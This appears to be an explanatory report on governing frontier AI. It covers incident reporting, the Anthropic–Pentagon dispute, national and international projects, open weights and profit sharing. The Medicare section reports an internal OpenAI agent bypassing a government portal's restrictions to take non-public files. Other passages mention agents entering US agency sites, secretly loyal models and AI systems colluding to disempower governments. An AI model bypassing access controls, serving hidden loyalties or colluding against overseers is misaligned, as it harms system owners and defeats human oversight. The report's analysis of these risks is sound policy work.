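Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been discussing an industry body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They plan to launch it by early 2027, and it would decide how companies should report incidents.

Self-regulation can work if a government backs it. American stockbrokers generally have to join a private body called FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. An AI standards body with similar backing could be useful because it could hire experts more quickly than a government can. Without that backing, a company that disliked a ruling could leave the body.

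### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI used an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions and retrieved non-public files.

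Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
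| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited about four weeks before emailing the Australian government. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. According to Görgen, OpenAI also left the breach off a list of incidents that it published with its own reporting protocol days after the email.

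The Australian government made mistakes too. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, a failure Albanese said the investigation would examine (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). After Services Australia received the email, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

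On the published facts, no rule clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia:

- Australia's data breach law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information they hold. OpenAI didn't run the portal, and there is no evidence that the agent obtained personal information.
- SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Most of these involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can also count, but only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have reported to California in any case, not to Australia.
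- The EU's duty also covers only serious incidents, and companies report them to European authorities.
- New York's law wasn't in force, and nobody had signed the White House accord.

Breaking into a government computer can be a crime in Australia, but that doesn't oblige the intruder to report it. Prosecutors might also struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

If a 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the breach by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because such a deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly would therefore have less to report. OpenAI also failed to notice when its agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC in the middle of the year,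 and researchers at Transluce found those intrusions instead. A reporting law therefore needs to require companies to keep and check records of what their agents do, as well as set a deadline.

Australia set up a taskforce and started a forensic investigation, and its government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could require companies to report directly to any foreign government whose systems their agents enter. Australia would still need a way to penalise a company based in California, such as restricting its sales in Australia.

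### Decisions no outsider can review

The Medicare agent was an internal system, and the strongest legal powers over AI companies mainly cover models they sell. The EU's law largely excludes models that a company uses only internally. The Commission can examine such a model if the company later sells it, but by then the company may have been using it for months.

California comes closest to covering internal use. Large developers must regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the companies do these assessments themselves, and the state keeps the summaries confidential. The office can't send inspectors to check what the models are doing.

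In the United States, an AI company can start a training run of any size without approval from an outside body with legal authority. The company also decides how much of its computing power to use to automate AI research, how closely to monitor its agents and which employees can use a model without safeguards. METR can now see some of this at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only under agreements with the companies.

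The choice of an AI's values and loyalties is almost as hard to review. A company must tell the EU about its training methods, but no American official has a routine right to examine the full training records of a model that a company keeps for itself. If an executive trained such a model to secretly obey him, the public would probably have to rely on an employee to notice and report it.

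## Should companies or a government control transformative AI?

A government that wanted to review these decisions could give inspectors a legal right to see them. It could also take over the research. Some people who distrust AI companies don't welcome a takeover, because it would give control of transformative AI to an institution that already has an army, a police force and the power to tax.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Power and AI* (2022), separates three things that need justifying when someone has power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to have it. A company that used superintelligence to cure diseases might be able to justify the first two but not the third. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so whoever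 chooses an AI's values should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, even if they are right about ethics themselves.

Their work suggests some of the questions to ask about any controller, and the dangers of AI add others:

- Legitimacy: do the people under its power have a fair say in who holds it?
- Competence: does it understand AI well enough to keep it safe?
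- Accountability: can somebody else find out what it did, and stop or punish it?
- Safety under competition: can it afford to slow down when AI becomes dangerous?
- Reversibility: if giving it control was a mistake, can people take control back?

An elected government has a better claim to legitimacy than a company, but mainly among its own citizens. Most of the people American AI will affect can't vote in American elections.

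### Whom does the public trust?

Most Americans have little confidence in either companies or the government to handle AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% said not too much or none. 62% said the same about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The questions cover different tasks, so the figures don't show whether Americans would rather have companies or the government in charge.

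In spring 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults that spring, respondents could choose more than one answer about who should make AI safety rules. The government was chosen by 54%, companies working together by 53%, and each company deciding for itself by 16%.

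These surveys are about regulating AI, and someone who wants the government to regulate companies may not want it to build superintelligence itself. They also predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have lowered trust in the companies.

### The case for competing companies

If several companies offer equally good AI, a customer who distrusts one can switch. The companies also employ most of the people who know how to build these systems. The state can tax, fine or sue all of them, and more impartially if it has no AI project of its own to protect. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it was too lenient with the industry.

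But competition can also make companies careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions finishes first. The winner's level of precautions is then the probability that its AI is safe. If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can take only so many precautions before the other finds it worthwhile to overtake by taking fewer. The limit is:

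leader's precautions = lead in skill ÷ hostility

Hostility is how bad losing would be, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. If the lead is 0.1 and hostility is 0.5, the leader's level of precaution is 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The model exaggerates the conflict by assuming that every precaution slows a company down and that only the winner matters. Real companies lose customers when their products cause accidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. But the conflict is real, because companies restrain each other best when they are nearly level, which is also when they have the most to lose by slowing down.

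Rival AI systems might not restrain each other either. Cotra points out that developers train their systems in broadly similar ways. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both turned out to have bad goals, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

The state's control over the companies is also less secure than it looks. Sharma and Monalisa argue that governments increasingly exercise public authority through systems that private companies build. Their example is Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. A government can still fine such a supplier, but it may hesitate if it depends on the supplier's software.

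### A company that governed

Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda doubts that competition makes AI companies safe, because they will compete for power with the state as well as with each other. In a column republished by ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), he compares them to the British East India Company. Founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, the company eventually minted coins, levied taxes, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as Britain's own army. In 1765 it won the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It increased them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned shares in the company or were paid by it.

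William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, gives a similar warning in Common Dreams' *Break up big tech*. He thinks governments still have the tools to break up such companies but lack "the political nerve" to use them. DT Next's *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled* compares Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion with Germany's GDP. This is a poor measure of power, since market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP is one year's output. The article's comparison of choke points is better. The Dutch East India Company controlled about 72% of the seaborne trade around the Cape in the 1710s, not far below Nvidia's share of the AI chip market.

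Unlike today's AI companies, the British East India Company had a legal monopoly from the Crown on English trade with Asia, and later the right to wage war. Its history is therefore at least as good a warning against government-created monopolies as against powerful companies. But competition didn't restrain the company, which built up much of its army while fighting its French rival in southern India.

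Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, but the British government did not take over the Company's Indian territories until 1858, after a rebellion. Indians had chosen neither the Company nor the government that replaced it. Moving control from a company to a state makes that control more legitimate only for people who have a say in that state.

### The case for a national project

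Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an investment fund focused on AI, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies to work with the government much as defence contractors do, so it would not have to buy them, and he expected their best researchers to move to a secure site.

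He had three main reasons. A startup can't protect its models from the spies of a determined state, but a government might. Superintelligence will have military uses, and he thought a chain of command that answers to an elected president, under a constitution that has survived more than two centuries, should make decisions about them, rather than a company's chief executive. And if a single project kept a secure lead over China, it could use some of that lead to make its AI safe, whereas several American companies would be racing each other.

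In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. A year later, Trump compared his new Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission gives scientists access to federal data and computers and leaves the companies in charge of their own models.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it hard to say whether merging the West's AGI projects would be good or bad overall, but guessed that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. Each company now has rivals that can offer a better product, expose its failures or help others defend themselves against it. A single project would have no Western rival. If it were joined to the government, the executive would also gain the best AI on top of its existing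 powers. At least one forecaster already considers heads of government a larger danger than company leaders.

They weren't convinced that a merger would end the race, either. American companies would stop competing with each other, but China might see a national project as a bid for military dominance and hurry to match it. The model above can illustrate this with invented numbers.

| | Lead | Hostility | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
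|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| One project, with a foreign rival no more hostile | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| One project, with a more hostile foreign rival | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this example, merging the companies doubles the lead, but the benefit disappears if merging them also doubles the hostility. The effect on security is just as uncertain, because one project would be easier to guard than several, but foreign spies would try much harder to get in. The government could also help private companies protect themselves without taking them over.

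Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution, but its checks depend on the courts and Congress knowing what the executive is doing. The original Manhattan Project is a poor precedent, because only a few members of Congress knew what they were funding, and Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A superintelligence project would have at least as much reason for secrecy. If it went wrong, voters could in principle replace the government responsible, but Hadshar and Davidson worry that a government with such AI might no longer depend on voters.

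### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the American government and Anthropic fought publicly over who decides how the armed forces may use AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

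That autumn, the department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. So the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about whether a supplier could prohibit them.

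On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause or be declared a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

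Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two declarations in different courts and won only one of the cases.

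| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because of a contract dispute |
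| Result | Declaration cancelled | Declaration upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the measures in March. She wrote that if the department worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports. By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was relying on its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also noted that the department kept negotiating after announcing the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the department was free to choose another supplier but had acted illegally in trying to make an example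 of Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law it was applying depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). In the court's view, Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the majority that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use.

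Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows that, under the majority's reading, a software company might count as a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying or push an update to its own product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive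 rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

### A usurper or a check?

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues against Anthropic on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argues that armed forces can't base their plans on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. He adds that Americans elected Trump rather than Amodei, and that a principle letting Anthropic forbid autonomous weapons would also let a supplier with different politics forbid the army to use its product to defend an ally.

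Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated the charge on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. If so, the department has a much stronger complaint, because those activities are a large part of its work. But the San Francisco court found that Anthropic had refused to compromise on only two uses.

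Many of Anthropic's supporters had no commercial reason to help it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Two points support their view that the company was a needed check. First, "lawful" means, in practice, whatever the executive's own lawyers accept until a court disagrees, and a court may never hear about a secret programme. Second, the uses in dispute could help a government hold on to power, since mass surveillance could help it suppress its opponents before an election and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to support it.

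Anthropic's refusal by itself doesn't look like usurpation. The company asked for terms the government disliked, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. If Claude had been far better than every alternative, the same refusal would have come close to a veto over military policy, and Thayer's argument would be much harder to answer. Competition therefore protected the government from Anthropic, but it also made Anthropic a weak check on the government, which could look for a less scrupulous supplier.

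The government's response is more worrying than the company's refusal. Threatening to cut a company off from every defence contractor, or to force it to supply its product, teaches other companies not to refuse, whereas a department that just stops buying from the company leaves it free to refuse again. A national project might leave no independent company that could refuse.

Neither side had clear authority from Congress on the two disputed uses. Congress could decide which autonomous weapons the armed forces may use and how they may apply AI to Americans' data. A law like that would have more legitimacy than Anthropic's terms of service or Hegseth's interpretation of "lawful", and a later Congress could change it.

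### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the White House accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence", now his administration's official term for AI.

STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government's role should be. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The group will also examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the group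 as a conventional regulator. The announced plan does not give it the power to license a model, inspect a company, stop a training run or fine anyone.

Some members of the Super Intelligence Force have considerable power in their own jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the AI companies. Michael wrote the memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

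The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It might help federal agencies respond faster to the next Hugging Face attack, but it adds no independent check on the president, who could use its advice to pressure a company he dislikes. Congress would probably have to pass a law to give the group binding new powers over AI companies or to make it answer to anyone but the president.

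## Should control be international, spread widely, or held by no one?

At an OpenAI staff meeting in mid-October 2026, Sam Altman described three ways the race to superintelligence might end. The Information reported his remarks on 19 October in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) summarises that report at length and attributes the account to two people who knew what he had said.

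- An international agency would inspect the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. Altman preferred this.
- The leading AI companies would merge, or do their most advanced work in one shared laboratory that supplied models to the countries taking part. Altman named this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, who had once suggested an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory.
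- One company would build AI that could improve itself, grow rich enough to deprive its competitors of chips, and in effect "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman named this the "Eliezer plan" after Yudkowsky.

Sam Altman said of a single company winning, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

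The names are a little unfair to Hassabis and Yudkowsky. In July, Hassabis had proposed only a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release, with testing voluntary at first. Yudkowsky used the destruction of chips as a stand-in for a pivotal act, and he now wants nobody to build superintelligence. Altman's list didn't include an ending in which nobody builds it, or one in which everybody has the most advanced AI.

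Some of his own employees heard the "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic because they associate Yudkowsky with that company, according to Inc. Russia. The ban Yudkowsky wants would stop Anthropic's work too. Other critics distrust the idea of cooperation itself. Meta and Nvidia oppose the standards body that OpenAI is setting up with Google and Anthropic because they think it would protect those three from smaller competitors, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). The companies' worries about antitrust law have also made many people suspect ulterior motives, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026).

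PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises an older and more damaging story. The New Yorker reported that Greg Brockman once suggested OpenAI could raise money by getting rival governments, possibly including China's and Russia's, to bid against each other. OpenAI calls this description ridiculous and says its staff discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting.

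Altman's preference for inspectors dates back to at least OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an agency like the IAEA. But he loses little by preferring one, because only governments can create it, and he told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime. In August he had complained about people who are so nervous about AI that they would trade away "a lot of liberty for safety" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*). An agency that could hold back a company's model would also trade some liberty for safety.

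### An agency that inspects

The IAEA owns no reactors or bombs. Countries keep their nuclear material, declare how much they have, and let inspectors check. A board of 35 countries votes on whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

Under the 2023 proposal, companies would likewise keep their models, but an international authority could inspect any project above a certain size, require audits, and restrict how the company used the model. Tracking computing power and electricity would help it find such projects. The proposal doesn't specify who would vote. If every country had one vote, countries without AI companies could outvote the United States and China, which lead in AI. If those two had vetoes, each could block a finding against itself.

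The nuclear agency's record on defection is mixed. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other countries had more than three years' warning and didn't prevent the test. A country that expelled AI inspectors might already have the trained model on its own soil. Other members could stop selling it advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, but the chips it already had would keep working for years.

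The agency also mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed choose which of their civilian sites it may visit. An AI agency would have to start with the leaders in AI, which is more like asking the United States and the Soviet Union to open their missile factories to each other. They agreed to something like that in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but that was more than forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

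Inspectors would also need something to measure. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. The main yardstick would be perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text:

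perplexity = exp(−average of the log probabilities the model gave to each correct next word)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

Inspectors could calculate perplexity with little compute, but they would have to keep the test text secret, because a model trained on it would score better than it should. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so inspectors would also need the other tests that Altman and Brockman mention.

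OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. For now, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept that promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

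### A joint laboratory

CERN gives each of its roughly 25 member states one vote on its council, although the richer ones pay more. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A joint AI laboratory could hardly copy the voting or publishing rules. The country that supplied most of the chips and researchers would be unlikely to accept one vote among 25, and if the laboratory published its models, anyone could take them.

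In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), written for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a better precedent. Intelsat was a consortium that the United States and several allies created in 1964, under a provisional agreement, to run communications satellites. Members bought shares and voted in proportion to them. The United States started with 61% of the votes, but on important matters it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. Its share fell as more countries joined, and a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. The United States could accept these terms because it kept most of the control at first, and the provisional agreement let members start before they had settled everything.

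Intelsat's members owned its satellites jointly, and an American company managed them. Joint ownership of an AI model would protect members less well, because the host country's army could occupy the data centres that run it. Members could spread the data centres over several countries and encrypt the model, splitting the key so that several members must combine their parts to unlock it. This would make a seizure harder, but the host's engineers would still know how to train another model.

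A junior partner in an international project can do little if the leading country stops sharing, as Britain learned with the atomic bomb. British scientists worked on the bomb in the United States under a 1943 agreement between the two governments. In 1946, Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which then had to develop its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

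Countries outside the project are another difficulty. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two superintelligence projects could not coexist as easily as two satellite networks, because they would be in a race. A laboratory that included China could end that race and remove the pressure to release models before they are safe. It would also be the only project of its kind, so a group that gained control of its board would face no competitor. As Huxiu notes, the struggle for power would continue inside the institution even after competition between companies ended.

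### What have the United States and China agreed?

Neither model would work for long without both the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost the same, except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI.

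In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but neither has promised to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council,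 who thinks that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Requiring a human to be involved does not ensure human control, since an officer might have only ten seconds to approve a recommendation.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent still wants American companies to keep their lead. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out the agency Altman prefers while Trump is president.

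Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A hotline for AI incidents is worth having, since AI agents have already broken into foreign computers by mistake. But agreeing on limits could take much longer. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972.

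### Giving everyone the models

Open-weight models spread control without a treaty. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't cut off a user it dislikes, and no government can force it to. Competitors can build on the published model, so a company has less to gain from being ahead. The best open-weight models are still somewhat behind the best closed ones, but they may be good enough for most purposes.

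Much of the industry says it supports open-weight models. In summer 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter asking American policymakers not to restrict them, and Google soon added its name. Anthropic was the only major AI developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). OpenAI signed but keeps its most powerful models closed, and Nvidia sells the chips that people would need to run anyone's model.

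Open weights may confer less power than they seem to, because using them at scale takes so many chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it takes up 1.4 terabytes. Holding it in memory takes about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, which together cost roughly $300,000. A newspaper or a university could buy or rent those chips. But it could not run a hundred thousand copies at once, as a large AI company could, and if it rents, it will probably rent from one of the few companies that own most of the world's AI computers.

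Open weights also help attackers. A criminal can train a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Defenders can use the same model, but they have to protect every system. If 98% of 10,000 hospitals fix a security hole before criminals exploit it, 200 remain exposed.

Publishing a model's weights may help a lone attacker more than it helps citizens who want a counterweight to the powerful. One copy of the model may be enough to find a security hole, while matching the workforce of a government or a large company could take a million copies and the chips to run them.

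Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make attacks harder so that people can share technology more safely. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that freedom survives more easily where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped its cantons govern themselves without a powerful central ruler. He would speed up defensive technologies such as clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics, and software with mathematical proofs of its security. He calls this programme d/acc, where the d can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised".

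Much of this would be useful whoever ends up controlling AI, and it could begin without a treaty. But installing new ventilation in every school takes decades, and AI might advance too quickly for that. Buterin evidently shares this worry, because in a 2025 follow-up he suggested building large AI chips that stop working unless they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't shut down some users while sparing others. This is a clever way to limit the power of whoever controls the switch, though governments would still have to agree on who that is.

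### Sharing the money

Companies could also keep control of AI and share the profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise, before anyone knows which of them will win, to give away part of any profits that are enormous compared with the world economy. In their example, a company would give away:

- nothing from profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output
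- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above that.

World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company with profits of 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion, roughly $30 for every person on Earth. This promise costs companies little today, because none has profits close to the $1.2 trillion at which the 20% rate begins.

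The payments might do a lot of good, but the people who receive them would have no say in whom the AI obeys or what it may do. The payments would also depend on whether a court could enforce the clause against what might be the most powerful company in history. People living on payments from AI profits would be in much the same position as citizens of an oil state, whose rulers don't need their taxes.

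Even owning shares may give little control. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, according to a headline in The News International. Those shares were worth about $55 billion at the offer price. But the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, so 5% of the ordinary shares would carry only about 2.5% of the votes. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the benefits of advanced AI, access to it and its governance should all be "widely and fairly shared", but a windfall clause shares only the benefits.

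### Nobody builds it

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when its conditions had been met.

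In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Opponents of such laws often say that China would build superintelligence first. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants AI companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the US government to negotiate a deal with China.

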